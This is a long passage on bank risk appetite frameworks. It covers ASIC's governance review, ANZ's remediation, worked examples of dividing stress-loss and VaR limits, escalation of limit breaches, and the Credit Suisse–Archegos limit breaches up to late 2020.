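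ASIC inferred from this that the boards had tacitly accepted more risk than they had approved. The directors had set the appetite and had the authority to make management return to it, so if they knowingly let a risk stay above their limit for two years, their real limit was higher than the written one. At the first company, ASIC saw in the minutes that the risk committee discussed particular compliance problems as they came up. It found no clear evidence that the committee pressed urgently to bring the company back within appetite or asked what the problems had in common.

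Managers reasonably replied that repairs are slow. Several companies told ASIC that their main obstacle was finding people with the right expertise. A bank can sell bonds in an afternoon, but rebuilding its customer identity checks may take years. Some of the contrast between financial and non-financial risk would therefore exist even if directors cared equally about both.

According to ASIC, a board facing a long repair can still bring in outside help, stop the activity that causes the breaches, or reconsider its stated appetite. One company said that if it expected to be outside appetite for a long time, it would change how it provided certain products. A board has the least excuse for not reconsidering its appetite, because doing so needs no scarce experts. Directors could vote for a higher limit that expires in a year, and would then have to defend it. If a board does none of these things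 for 30 months, it seems fair to describe that as tacit acceptance.

It assumes that the directors knew, and some of them may have been given too much to read. The packs for risk committee meetings averaged nearly 300 pages, and just over 700 at one company. One chair, whose directors had recently received 900 pages for a round of board and committee meetings, thought 130 would have been enough. The committees met for between 10 and 37 hours a year.

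The minutes also show that directors were not ignoring non-financial matters. In 2018 ASIC counted more signs of active oversight on these than on financial matters. But when an item didn't need a decision, most of that oversight consisted of questions or requests for information. At one board meeting, management made three requests for approval that it should have brought to the directors earlier, and the board expressed concern each time but approved all three.

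### Objections to the review

Lawyers who advise large companies were mostly unimpressed. A commentary from Conventus Law (2019) pointed to the sample of seven companies and found the results unsurprising. Bednall, in *ASIC's Governance Foray*, complained that ASIC had left out Macquarie, Suncorp, QBE, the regional banks and every company outside finance. Bednall also objected to the cost, and to ASIC using compulsory powers to join a governance debate rather than to enforce the law. Halstead and Giordano (2019), in *A call to action on non-financial risk*, noted that the royal commission had already identified the seven as non-compliant, and doubted that the findings would apply to financial companies with sound practices. Although the review criticized company directors, the head of the Australian directors' institute called it useful and timely in AICD's *ASIC Corporate Governance Taskforce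 report* (2019).

The small sample is a good reason to doubt ASIC's observations when it recommends them to the boards of all large listed companies. Seven firms from one troubled industry can't show how common the problem is in mining or retail. The sample size is a much weaker objection to the findings about Australian banking, because the seven included the country's four largest banks.

The reliance on minutes is a more serious weakness, and ASIC admits that the minutes were often brief and formulaic. Six of the companies' risk committees held closed sessions, typically without management or with only the CRO present, and two kept no minutes of them. A director may have objected strongly in one of those sessions without any record of it. This weakens the inference of tacit acceptance, but it doesn't affect the durations, which come from comparing each company's own measures with its own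 appetite.

ASIC also focused on compliance. Halstead and Giordano listed what the definition of non-financial risk leaves out, including reputational, environmental and cyber-security risk, and Bednall wondered whether ASIC had avoided the more difficult subjects. ASIC's findings are a poor guide to how boards oversee reputational risk. But compliance risk ought to be among the easier of these risks to measure, because a company can count the times it breaks the law, so boards that struggled with it probably weren't doing better on reputation.

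### Should a bank promise full compliance?

ASIC found that some of the companies that were consistently outside their risk appetite had promised full compliance in their appetite statements. There is still a reasonable case for making that promise, because the law requires full compliance and staff may treat a published limit of ten errors as permission to make ten. Lawyers suing the bank could also use a document in which directors had accepted a certain number of breaches, and Bednall warned that the risk-management material ASIC had collected might surface in class actions.

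ASIC accepted that such statements send a message to staff, but said the message loses much of its force if nobody faces consequences when the company falls short. If a company knows that its statement bears no relation to its actual position, because it has never complied fully or has been outside its appetite for some time, the statement can confuse or even mislead employees and regulators. ASIC preferred statements that also set out what should happen after a breach, including who reports it and how the company puts it right.

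ASIC's argument is stronger, mainly because a zero limit makes the reports less informative. A large bank will always have some breaches, so the indicator is red every month, and directors can't distinguish an ordinary month from a terrible one. A zero limit also makes ASIC's own evidence harder to interpret. Thirty months outside an appetite of zero might mean that a company was badly run, or only that its limit was impossible to meet, but the limit wasn't restraining anyone in either case.

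The bank can keep both the promise and the number by telling staff that it expects them to obey every law and telling management what it must do when more than ten accounts in 2,000 are wrong. Restricting the promise to deliberate breaches isn't enough. ASIC questioned whether an appetite should depend on the cause of a breach, and a customer wrongly charged a fee loses money whether or not anyone intended it.

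### What regulators have found and required since

These problems can last for years, as they have at ANZ, one of the seven. In 2019 its main supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), made it hold an extra A$500 million of capital because of weaknesses in how it managed non-financial risk. APRA raised the amount to A$750 million in 2024. In April 2025 APRA raised it again, to A$1 billion, and ANZ gave a court-enforceable undertaking to fix the weaknesses (APRA, 2025).

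If shareholders expect a 10 percent return, that capital costs the bank about A$100 million a year. This puts a dollar figure on ANZ's non-financial risk, although the figure reflects APRA's patience more than any expected loss. APRA described the bank as financially sound and said the regulator would not wait for a serious problem to develop. The United States takes nearly the opposite approach, and examiners there now have instructions to concentrate on material financial risks.

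For its *Global Markets Business Review* (2025), Oliver Wyman examined more than 1,400 documents and held over 110 interviews about ANZ's trading business. It found that managers saw a monthly dashboard rating each risk red, amber or green, but the business's risk appetite statement didn't define where each color began or give clear guidance on what to do as a measure neared its threshold. Some types of risk had no early warning at all. Six years earlier, five of ASIC's seven companies had similarly been unable to tell when they were approaching their compliance appetite. Oliver Wyman still considered the business's overall approach to risk appetite appropriate and its financial limits well defined.

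ANZ's *Root Cause Analysis Summary* (2025), a later review of the whole bank, describes a "good news" culture in which reports often described non-financial risk positively despite obvious problems. People were reluctant to deliver bad news and tended to respond mainly once a problem had become too large to ignore. Better thresholds won't help much in a bank like that unless someone independent collects the numbers. ANZ expects the fixes to take three to four years.

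Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026) dates the weaknesses to a self-assessment ANZ carried out in 2018. ANZ launched the first package of work in February 2026, which included a new appetite statement for non-financial risk. The same month, it downgraded its governance work from green to amber, partly because its risk appetite documents were progressing more slowly than planned. The overall program was still on track at the end of March.

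Promontory also suggested that ANZ set tolerances for the program's measures of success and tighten them each year. Boards could tighten their risk appetite limits the same way. A bank that finds wrong fees on 2 percent of its accounts will breach a 0.5 percent limit for years. If it sets the limit at 1.5 percent this year, 1 percent next year and 0.5 percent the year after, a breach will mean the repair is behind schedule.

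APRA has rewritten its general rules on governance. According to AICD's *APRA moves forward with major governance reforms*, APRA conceded that its standards placed about 150 obligations on boards and distracted them from strategy and risk. It proposed letting boards delegate more, but not the risk appetite. Allens' *APRA's most significant governance reforms in years are now open for consultation* (2026) lists the duties that boards had to keep under the June 2026 draft, including setting and monitoring the risk appetite and overseeing the company's risk culture. APRA finalized the standard, CPS 510, on November 26, 2026, according to its *Changes to governance* (2026). The standard takes effect in January 2028, and APRA is consulting on guidance for applying it.

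## Dividing the board's appetite into limits

A lender or trader can't do much with a figure of $4 billion, so the bank with $27 billion of capital has to turn it into limits on particular loans, desks and borrowers. In the 2014 survey by IACPM and PwC, 68 percent of institutions named allocating the appetite as a challenge, more than named any other.

### From one figure to many limits

Suppose the bank's executives divide the $4 billion as follows, and assume for simplicity that the bank would earn nothing during the stress.

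| Share of the appetite | Stress loss | Divided into |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | $2.4bn | Companies $1.1bn, mortgages $0.7bn, cards and personal loans $0.6bn |
| Trading | $0.8bn | Corporate bonds $400m, government bonds $250m, currencies $150m |
| Operational and conduct losses | $0.5bn | Not divided |
| Held back by the CRO | $0.3bn | Not divided |

The CRO holds the $300 million in reserve. If a business has a good case for a higher limit halfway through the year, the CRO can release some of the reserve without reducing another business's limit. The $500 million is an estimate of what fraud, system failures and fines might cost in the scenario. The bank sets aside capital for those losses, but that doesn't permit anyone to cause them, so the bank still needs separate limits on things like charging the wrong fees.

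The manager of the property loans can't use a stress-loss limit directly, so the risk staff convert it into a ceiling on lending. Suppose the $1.1 billion for companies includes $480 million for commercial property. In the board's scenario, 8 percent of these loans default and the bank loses 40 percent of each defaulted loan, or 3.2 percent of the total. The $480 million limit therefore allows up to $15 billion of loans. The ceiling also needs a condition on loan quality, perhaps that no loan exceeds 65 percent of the building's value, because riskier loans would lose more than 3.2 percent.

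An average loss rate also hides the risk of lending too much to one borrower. If one developer owes $1.5 billion, the calculation includes a loss of only $48 million on that debt, but the bank would lose $600 million if the developer defaulted. A counterparty limit of $400 million on any one borrower reduces the largest such loss to $160 million.

A concentration limit caps the bank's total exposure, across all its businesses, to borrowers who might fail together. The corporate bond desk may hold $2 billion of developers' bonds on top of the $15 billion of property loans, and neither of the two businesses' managers sees the total. JPMorgan had no specific concentration limits on the credit derivatives portfolio that lost more than $6 billion in 2012. Limits by risk type also apply across businesses. A rise in interest rates could hurt both fixed-rate mortgages and government bonds, so the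 bank limits the total it could lose from such a rise. A developer's bond may count toward the desk's stress limit, the developer's counterparty limit and the property concentration limit, and the desk can buy it only if all three have room.

Many banks do not divide their appetite this far. In the IACPM and PwC survey, 97 percent of institutions allocated their appetite at least one level below the whole institution, 72 percent at least two levels and 42 percent at least three. Only half allocated it to lower-level businesses such as credit cards. One respondent was waiting to see whether front-line officers needed an appetite at all, and asked, "What does this mean anyway?" The question is reasonable when the appetite is expressed as a share of stress loss, but a lender would easily understand a ceiling of $15 billion. A bank that stops at the second level probably has older limits on its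 traders and borrowers, but it still has to check that positions within those limits would keep it within its appetite.

Only 38 percent of respondents allocated risk appetite to legal entities, and one thought doing so added no value. The Financial Stability Board asks for this allocation where relevant. A foreign subsidiary can run short of capital while the group has plenty, and the group may not be able to move money there quickly.

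### Why stress losses add up

The executives can simply add the shares in the table because they all describe the same event. If lending would lose $2.4 billion in the board's scenario and trading would lose $0.8 billion, together they would lose $3.2 billion. Nobody has to estimate how likely the two losses are to coincide, because the scenario already assumes that they do. For any scenario *s*:

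total loss(*s*) = lending loss(*s*) + trading loss(*s*) + operational and conduct losses(*s*)

Dividing the board's appetite among businesses only works if they all use the same scenario. If each picks the event that hurts it most, the losses add up to more than the bank could lose in either event. Trading does worst when interest rates jump, losing $800 million while lending loses $1.5 billion. Lending does worst in a recession with falling rates, losing $2.4 billion while trading loses $300 million. The two worst cases add up to $3.2 billion, but neither event costs the bank more than $2.7 billion. The error is on the cautious side, but it leaves $500 million of the board's appetite unused.

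A more dangerous mistake is for businesses to make conflicting assumptions in the same scenario. Say the corporate bond desk has bought protection against defaults from an insurer, and the bank has also lent that insurer $300 million. If the lenders assume the insurer fails and the traders assume it pays their claims, each loss estimate looks reasonable but the total loss estimate is too low. The Financial Stability Board tells banks to consider how risks in different businesses interact and compound, and to run stress tests on the whole institution as well as on its parts.

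Stress losses are convenient to divide into limits, but many of the firms in the Senior Supervisors Group's 2010 review still set limits without them, and trouble collecting data made the change harder. In the IACPM and PwC survey four years later, capital requirements driven by stress tests constrained most institutions as a whole, but only about 25 percent applied them directly to the business lines that took the risk. Concentration limits were the most common constraint on business lines.

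Practice has probably improved since then. Macquarie, for example, now uses stress tests to calibrate its tolerances. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, specified a fall in capital and asked banks to identify geopolitical events that could cause it. The exercise still highlighted some weaknesses in the banks' stress-testing frameworks, according to Newsquawk's *ECB 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*. If a bank bases its limits on a poorly designed scenario, the limits will be poor too.

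### Why VaR limits don't

Trading desks usually have limits on value-at-risk (VaR) too. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should stay within over a set period, at a stated probability. A desk with a one-day, 99 percent VaR of $30 million can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. VaR doesn't measure how far losses on those days could exceed $30 million.

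The desks' VaRs don't add up because their bad days don't always coincide. The usual formula for combining them is:

combined VaR = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × VaRᵢ × VaRⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the profits and losses of desks *i* and *j*, and a desk's correlation with itself is 1. Suppose the invented bank gives its three desks VaR limits of $30 million, $40 million and $50 million, and every pair of desks has the same correlation, ρ. If all three desks use their full limits, their combined VaR in millions of dollars is:

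√(30² + 40² + 50² + 2ρ(30×40 + 30×50 + 40×50)) = √(5,000 + 9,400ρ)

That is about $71 million at a correlation of zero, $98 million at 0.5, and $120 million, the plain sum, at 1.

If the bank-wide limit is $75 million and the desks are uncorrelated, all three can use their full limits and the bank still has about $4 million to spare. A correlation of only 0.07 puts the total over $75 million. At 0.5, the bank is 31 percent over its limit even though no desk has exceeded its own.

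Correlations tend to rise in a crisis, when investors sell many kinds of assets at once, but traders can also raise them in a calm market. The correlation in the formula is between the desks' results, so it depends on what the desks hold. If two desks have opposite bets on interest rates and one reverses its bet, the correlation between their results can go from strongly negative to strongly positive in an afternoon.

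The formula is exact when the VaRs share the same period and probability, the desks' average profit over that period is zero, and their results jointly follow a normal distribution. A 99 percent VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations, and the formula is the usual rule for the standard deviation of a sum, multiplied by 2.33. It also holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions, some of which produce extreme losses more often than the normal distribution does.

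The formula can fail badly for options and credit, where losses are often rare but large. Suppose two desks have each sold protection on a different company. Each has a 0.9 percent chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Because that chance is below 1 percent, each desk's 99 percent VaR is zero, and the formula gives a combined VaR of zero. But if the defaults are independent, there is a 1.8 percent chance that at least one desk loses $100 million, so the true combined VaR is $100 million. A bank can avoid the formula by revaluing all its positions together under several hundred days of past market movements, but the result depends on whether those days include a crisis.

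The bank could shrink the desks' limits to $18.75 million, $25 million and $31.25 million, which sum to the bank-wide limit of $75 million. Where the formula holds, desks that stayed within these limits could never breach the bank-wide limit. But if the desks were uncorrelated, they could use only $44 million of the $75 million. Limits of about $23 million, $30 million and $38 million would keep the desks within the bank-wide limit up to a correlation of 0.5.

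It is probably better to keep the larger limits, calculate the combined VaR every day and decide in advance who must cut positions when it is too high. With all three desks at their original limits and a correlation of 0.5, cutting the largest desk's VaR by $1 million lowers the total by about $860,000, while the same cut at the smallest desk lowers it by about $760,000. The head of trading has to choose which desk cuts, since each desk head has obeyed the only limit he or she controls.

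### How many limits, and who owns them

The Financial Stability Board tells banks to weigh the coverage they get from more limits against the cost of monitoring them. Too many limits can make each one less effective. If a bank has 2,000 limits and breaches each one on one trading day in 250, its risk staff will face an average of eight breaches a day and will soon treat them as routine. With too few limits, a desk can take risks that the bank doesn't measure. A desk with only a VaR limit could keep selling the kind of default protection described above, because each company's default is too unlikely to affect the desk's VaR until the desk has sold protection on several companies. A reasonable test for any proposed limit is whether anyone would sell a position or stop lending because of it.

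Directors need to see only a few of these limits. The Senior Supervisors Group found that when directors received too many detailed measures, the discussion drifted away from their main concerns.

Each limit also needs an owner with the power to reduce the risk. Under the OCC (2023) guidelines for large national banks, the businesses set limits for their own units, and the independent risk function sets the concentration limits. It makes sense for the risk function to set concentration limits because no business head sees every exposure to, for example, property developers. Letting businesses set their own units' limits gives them a lot of influence over their constraints, although the guidelines require their policies to be consistent with the bank's risk appetite statement and concentration limits. The risk function should tell the CEO and the board if its assessment differs significantly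 from a business's, and tell the board if it differs significantly from the CEO's.

### Where to put early-warning levels

Under the Financial Stability Board's Principles, executives must act in time on exposures that are close to a limit, but the Principles don't define "close". It would be more logical for a bank to base its definition on how much each risk could grow before anyone could stop it than to use the same percentage of every limit, such as 80 or 90 percent, as some banks might.

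The invented bank's traders have a stress-loss limit of $800 million. If their stress loss can rise by $40 million on a bad day and they need one day to cut their positions, the early-warning level can be as high as $760 million. In a crisis, when buyers are scarce, they might need five days, so the warning would have to come at $600 million. A board that cares mostly about crises should choose the lower figure.

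Property loans grow more slowly but are much harder to reduce. Suppose the bank adds $300 million of them a month and needs five months to stop, because it has already promised the money. Its economists may also raise their estimate of the loss rate from 3.2 to 3.6 percent, which would cut the loans that the $480 million limit allows from $15 billion to $13.3 billion. To leave room for both, the warning must come at about $11.8 billion of loans. At the current loss rate, that is a stress loss of $379 million, or 79 percent of the limit.

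If an early-warning level is so low that a healthy business spends most of the year above it, managers learn to ignore it.

### Lending unused room

At any given time, some businesses are well below their limits while others want more room. The Financial Stability Board lists three ways to raise one business's limit without exceeding the bank's appetite: increase the bank's capacity, reduce risk in another business, or transfer another business's unused room. The Senior Supervisors Group described senior managers and the board's risk committee making such transfers by "borrowing" from one business's allotment.

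Stress losses in a common scenario can be added together, so if trading uses only $500 million of its $800 million limit, the CRO can move $200 million to lending and the total stays at $4 billion. Moving VaR limits between desks can change the bank's combined risk. If $10 million moves from the $30 million desk to the $50 million desk, the limits still sum to $120 million, but the combined VaR rises from $71 million to $75 million at zero correlation, and from $98 million to $100 million at a correlation of 0.5. The increase occurs because concentrating risk in one desk reduces diversification.

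The main argument for lending unused room is that leaving it idle costs the bank money. At a 10 percent return on capital, trading's unused $300 million costs $30 million a year in forgone returns. Lending it out may also make a business less tempted to fill its limit just to avoid losing it in next year's allocation.

But unused room is often an unofficial cushion. If businesses typically use three quarters of their limits, the bank's actual stress loss is nearer $3 billion than $4 billion. Letting businesses trade unused room efficiently would push that loss toward $4 billion without a board decision. The bank may also be unable to get the room back when it needs it. A trading desk can sell its bonds in days, but a property loan may last seven years, so room that trading lends to the property business may be tied up for that long.

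Transfers of limits between businesses seem reasonable when the CRO approves each one, rechecks the concentration limits and sets an expiry date that the business receiving the limit can meet. A permanent shift of limits from trading to property is a change of strategy and belongs in the annual plan.

### Budgets and pay

An income budget can make a limit unworkable. If property loans earn a margin of 1.5 percent, the $15 billion ceiling allows $225 million of income. A budget of $260 million would require $17.3 billion of loans, with a stress loss of about $555 million against a limit of $480 million. The manager would have to miss the budget, breach the limit or make riskier loans at higher margins. The last option is the worst for the bank because it wouldn't see the added risk by checking total loans against the ceiling.

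In the 2010 interviews, most firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that they had clearly linked their frameworks to planning and budgeting. Once senior managers had checked a business's plan against the framework, the framework determined the business's limits. Firms also found that businesses made far fewer unsuitable proposals when they knew the framework well. Yet many firms told junior staff about it only on a need-to-know basis, partly because they thought these employees would focus too much on limits. One firm, by contrast, held more than 200 staff meetings about its framework in a year.

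Pay matters because a limit caps risk without giving anyone a reason to stay well below the cap. Suppose two desks each make $50 million, one with a stress loss of $100 million and the other with $300 million. If bonuses depend on profit alone, both desks get the same amount. If the bank first charges each desk 10 percent of its stress loss, their profits for bonus purposes become $40 million and $20 million.

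Some of the firms in the 2010 interviews tied pay or promotion to the framework, and some dismissed people who disregarded it. At one firm, the CRO regularly reported to the board's pay committee on how each business had performed against the framework. But most firms did little of this. Charging for risk gives traders another reason to argue for a low estimate of their risk, which makes the independence of the risk staff more important.

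### Adding up exposures in time

A bank can apply these limits only if it knows its total exposures. Suppose the limit on one company is $400 million. The bank has lent the company $200 million, holds $120 million of its bonds and would lose $150 million on derivatives if the company failed. These exposures are recorded in three separate systems, and each is well below the limit, but the total is $470 million. If the systems record the company under different names, or one lists only a subsidiary, the bank may not discover the breach until the company is in trouble.

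A late total is nearly as bad. If the trading division's stress loss can rise by $40 million a day and the bank takes ten days to calculate it, the true figure could exceed the reported one by $400 million, half the limit. To allow for that delay and one more day to cut positions, the bank would have to lower the early-warning level from $760 million to $360 million. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, some firms' systems lacked the capacity to calculate VaR properly during the 2008 crisis, and some firms found errors in VaR figures they had already reported.

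In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles for collecting and reporting risk data and gave the largest banks three years to comply. The committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports how supervisors graded 31 global banks using data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with every principle, and no principle was fully met by all 31. The average grade for timeliness had fallen since 2019.

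Most of the banks largely or fully complied with most of the principles, and some grades may have fallen because supervisors were inspecting more closely. But the banks rated themselves more generously than the supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while still running repair programs that would take years.

The Basel Committee attributed the slow progress largely to old and fragmented computer systems, manual work and a lack of attention from boards and senior managers. Banks had often underfunded their repairs. Supervisors mostly responded with letters and demands for independent reviews. They very rarely used stronger measures, such as extra capital requirements or limits on dividends, so a bank usually risked little by delaying expensive work on its systems.

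More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though it includes no comparable grades. According to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), some banks have significant difficulty producing timely, accurate and complete reports on unexpected questions, particularly in a crisis. Kutler's *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (2026) reports that the ECB sees major progress but considers some repairs unfinished, and has made the subject a supervisory priority through 2027.

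The Basel Committee suggests that banks practice producing such reports in good times. The hypothetical bank's chief risk officer could pick a property developer, ask how much the whole bank would lose if that developer failed, and measure how long the answer takes.

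## Monitoring limits and escalating breaches

Once a bank can add up its exposures, it will sometimes find one above its limit. Nothing happens automatically. The desk still holds the position and may be making money on it, so whether the limit has any effect depends on what people do over the next few days.

### A breach from detection to closure

At the bank with $27 billion of capital, trading has a stress-loss limit of $800 million and an early-warning level of $760 million. On Friday its stress loss is at the early-warning level. On Monday a pension fund needs cash quickly, and the corporate bond desk buys $1 billion of bonds from it at a good price. The bonds would lose 15 percent, or $150 million, in the board's scenario. Currencies also swing sharply that day, which makes some of trading's options riskier and adds $40 million to the stress loss. In the overnight calculation, trading's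 stress loss is $950 million.

On Tuesday morning the risk staff check the figure for duplicate trades, old prices and hedges that the system has missed. Such errors are common enough to make the check worthwhile, but it needs a deadline, such as noon. Until they find an error, the staff should treat trading as over its limit. If a breach counts only after it is proved, anyone who would rather not deal with it can keep asking for more checks.

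The staff then work out the cause. They recalculate the stress loss without Monday's purchases and get $800 million, which is at the limit but not over it. That makes this an active breach, meaning that new trades caused it. If market moves alone had carried the figure past $800 million, the breach would have been passive. (A new model or corrected data can also produce a breach without any change in the bank's real risk.)

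An active breach occurs when someone buys without room under the limit and nobody stops the purchase. A passive breach is nobody's fault, and selling at once into a falling market can be expensive, so a bank can reasonably allow more time to cure it. But the bank could lose just as much from either kind, and in both cases the desk should stop adding risk. Traders will usually prefer the passive label, so risk staff should assign it.

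Trading can get back to its limit by selling the bonds. Selling all $1 billion in a day might cost 2 percent, or $20 million, while selling over three weeks might cost $5 million. If the severe scenario has a 4 percent chance of occurring in any year, its chance over three weeks is about 0.23 percent, so the extra $150 million at risk has an expected cost of only about $350,000. These numbers favor selling slowly, but they rest on a probability that nobody knows well, and similar numbers would favor waiting in nearly every breach at every desk. The bank is safer letting trading wait only with permission and until a fixed date.

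The desk could hedge more quickly than it could sell, by buying protection that pays out if an index of corporate bonds falls. The board's scenario assumes that all corporate bonds fall together, so enough protection would cut the calculated stress loss by $150 million. But if only the companies whose bonds the desk bought get into trouble, the index will barely move and the hedge will pay almost nothing. The risk staff should give full credit only to a hedge on those same companies.

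The CRO can also grant an exception. In this case the CRO could lend trading $150 million from the $300 million reserve and take it back in steps, setting the limit at $950 million this week, $900 million next week, $850 million the week after and $800 million from then on. The CRO should write down the reason, the expiry date and what will happen if trading misses it, such as an immediate sale at whatever price the market offers. Someone more senior should approve any extension, because the CRO has a reason not to admit that the first exception was a mistake.

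Until the breach is over, the risk staff report the stress loss every day against that schedule. They close the breach when the loss, measured with the same scenario and method as on the day the breach began, is back within $800 million. If the breach ends because somebody raised the limit or made the scenario less severe, the staff should record that separately, since the bank's risk hasn't fallen.

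### Who must know, and what each can decide

Trading's stress loss is $950 million, lending's is $2.2 billion, and estimated operational and conduct losses are $500 million, so the bank's total is $3.65 billion. Trading has breached its limit, but the total is still within the board's appetite of $4 billion. It is above the bank-wide early-warning level of $3.2 billion, though. With the other two figures unchanged, the total crossed that level when trading's stress loss passed $500 million, so the executives should have been discussing it well before Monday.

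The urgency depends on how fast the remaining $350 million could be used up. If trading's stress loss rises by $40 million each bad day, it would take nearly nine bad days in a row. But lending still has $200 million of unused room under its own limit. If lending uses it all, only $150 million remains, enough for fewer than four bad days, so the head of lending also needs to know about trading's breach.

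The bank might set out its procedure like this:

| Who | When they hear | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Head of trading | Tuesday morning | Which positions to sell or hedge |
| CRO | Tuesday morning | Whether trading may add risk, when it must be back at $800 million, and whether to lend it part of the reserve |
| CEO and CFO | Tuesday afternoon | Whether lending must hold back its unused room; the CEO also hears appeals against the CRO |
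| Chair of the board's risk committee | Wednesday | Whether to call a meeting or demand a faster reduction |
| Full board | Next meeting, or immediately if the total nears $4 billion | Whether to accept a stress loss above $4 billion |

The deadlines in this example are invented. The Financial Stability Board's Principles use words like "promptly" and "timely" and give no number of days. Under the Principles, the CRO must escalate a material limit breach to the board and the CEO if it puts the bank at risk of exceeding its appetite. The FSB also asks the CEO to establish a policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of serious breaches, and asks directors to make sure that someone takes appropriate action. It doesn't define "material" or "serious", so a CRO under pressure from the head of trading may decide that a breach doesn't qualify. A bank can avoid this by setting a numerical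 threshold in advance. In this example, the bank could require that the risk committee's chair be told within a day of any breach by a whole division while the total is above $3.2 billion.

In the United States, the OCC's guidelines for large national banks have a separate part on processes for limit breaches.

### What authority the CRO needs

A chief risk officer (CRO) who can only report a breach depends on the business to end it. Under the Financial Stability Board's Principles for an Effective Risk Appetite Framework, business heads should cooperate with the risk function and not interfere with it. But the Principles don't explicitly give the CRO a veto over trades, so a bank that wants its CRO to have one has to write it into its own rules.

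The most useful power is to stop a trade before it happens. On Monday the corporate bond desk had at most $40 million of room under the limit for a purchase that needed $150 million. If the trading system had checked the purchase against the limit, it could have blocked the order until the CRO's staff approved an exception. Refusing the exception then would have cost the bank only a possible profit. By Tuesday the bank owns the bonds, so refusing means selling $1 billion of bonds at a loss.

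After a breach, the CRO needs to be able to forbid new risk and set a deadline for reducing exposure without the business's consent. The head of trading should probably choose what to sell, because traders know better which positions they can sell at the lowest cost. If the CRO chooses which bonds to sell and their price then recovers, the CRO gets the blame and the head of trading can disown the result. The CRO should take over the sales only if trading misses the deadline.

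The CRO also needs to control which scenarios are run and have direct access to individual positions, because a risk officer who has to ask the business to run each calculation must wait until the business has time.

Appeals are harder to design. The head of trading should be able to challenge the CRO, who will sometimes be wrong. But a CEO who hears the appeal is also responsible for profits, and the profit the bank gives up by refusing a trade is much easier to see than the loss it avoids. Directors can offset some of the pressure to approve trades if they receive a report of every appeal, including the ones the CRO wins.

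### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, the family office of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, repeatedly exceeded its limits at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse for most of a year before defaulting in March 2021. The default cost the bank about $5.5 billion. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes the breaches in unusual detail. A committee of four directors commissioned it from a law firm, which held more than 80 interviews and collected more than 10 million documents and other data.

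Archegos mostly used swaps to bet on shares. In each swap, Credit Suisse paid Archegos any rise in the shares' price, and Archegos paid Credit Suisse any fall, plus interest. The bank bought the shares itself, so its gains and losses canceled out as long as Archegos kept paying. If Archegos stopped paying after a fall, the bank would have to sell the shares at a loss, with only Archegos's deposit, called initial margin, to cover the loss.

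That margin averaged 20 percent until 2019, when Archegos asked for better terms and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5 percent. The margin was also fixed in dollars for the life of each swap, typically two years. If $100 million of shares doubled in price, the bank had $200 million of shares to sell after a default, but still only $7.5 million of margin, or 3.75 percent. In return for the lower rate, Archegos agreed to post extra margin on positions that were large relative to daily trading in the shares. The bank also gained the right to call for more margin at its discretion, but the business never used either protection.

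The credit risk department, which was independent of the business, set two limits for Archegos. One capped potential exposure, a model's estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5 percent of outcomes. The other capped scenario exposure, the loss that margin wouldn't cover if share prices fell 30 percent in developed markets and 45 percent in emerging markets and Japan. A risk team inside the business was supposed to keep Archegos within both limits.

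During 2020 Archegos shifted to betting heavily on rising share prices, and its exposures grew:

| Date | Exposure | Limit | What Credit Suisse did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure, $203 million | $20 million | Asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margins, and it was |
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure, $828 million | $250 million | Discussed a new margin formula but never introduced it |
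| August 2020 | Potential exposure, $528 million | $20 million | Changed to a milder scenario |
| September 2020 | Scenario exposure at a UK subsidiary, $799 million | $400 million | Raised the subsidiary's appetite to $900 million for a few weeks |
| January 2021 | Potential exposure, $46 million | $20 million | Raised the limit to $50 million, and the scenario limit to $500 million |
| February 2021 | Potential exposure, $529 million | $50 million | Asked for $750 million more margin and accepted $500 million |

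#### The milder scenario

At the end of August 2020, the head of the business's risk team asked to assess Archegos under a "Bad Week" scenario, in which share prices fall 20 percent in developed markets and 30 percent in emerging ones. The team head argued that the bank would face a shorter period of stress because Archegos had positions in large, heavily traded companies and the bank could end the swaps on any day. The credit risk department agreed.

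That would have been reasonable if the bank had been willing to end the swaps, but the business regarded even a call for more margin as a "nuclear" option. The change didn't end the breach, and on September 1 the exposure was still nearly twice the limit. By January 2021 Archegos estimated that selling its whole portfolio would take between two weeks and a month.

On September 3 the credit analyst who covered Archegos complained to a supervisor that everyone on the business's risk team with the courage to refuse a client had left. The team's new head had spent years in sales, with Archegos as a client, and had never held a risk job. The supervisor agreed that the team wasn't managing the risk aggressively enough. When the two asked the team again, it said it was making progress.

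#### A committee without a deadline

Credit Suisse had already received a warning in March 2020, when another fund, Malachite, defaulted and cost the bank $214 million. The bank had earned less than $7 million of revenue from Malachite over six years. Internal auditors found that the bank had paid too little attention to limit breaches and hadn't used its right to call for more margin. The bank then created a committee of senior business and risk executives to review clients whose risk was large relative to the revenue they brought in.

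The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, on September 29, 2020. The head of the business's risk team told members that the business and the credit risk department had already agreed on what to do. The committee asked the credit risk department to report any changes and decided to discuss the client again at a future meeting. The committee, which one member later said had no "teeth", set no date for that meeting or for ending the breaches, and didn't discuss Archegos again until March 8, 2021.

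#### The temporary increase and the new limits

The UK subsidiary that held the swaps had its own risk appetite limit for such exposures, which was $400 million for a fund with Archegos's credit rating. If the exposure to Archegos was not back within that limit before October 6, the breach would go to the subsidiary's risk management committee. On October 2, the credit risk department asked for a temporary increase to $900 million, noting that a sudden demand for margin might cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship".

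The subsidiary's CRO approved the request without setting conditions or a deadline for curing the breach. The same executive was also CRO of the whole investment bank and co-chaired the committee that had just discussed Archegos. The bank extended the increase when it was about to expire, and in December it moved the swaps to another UK subsidiary, whose appetite of $800 million Archegos immediately exceeded.

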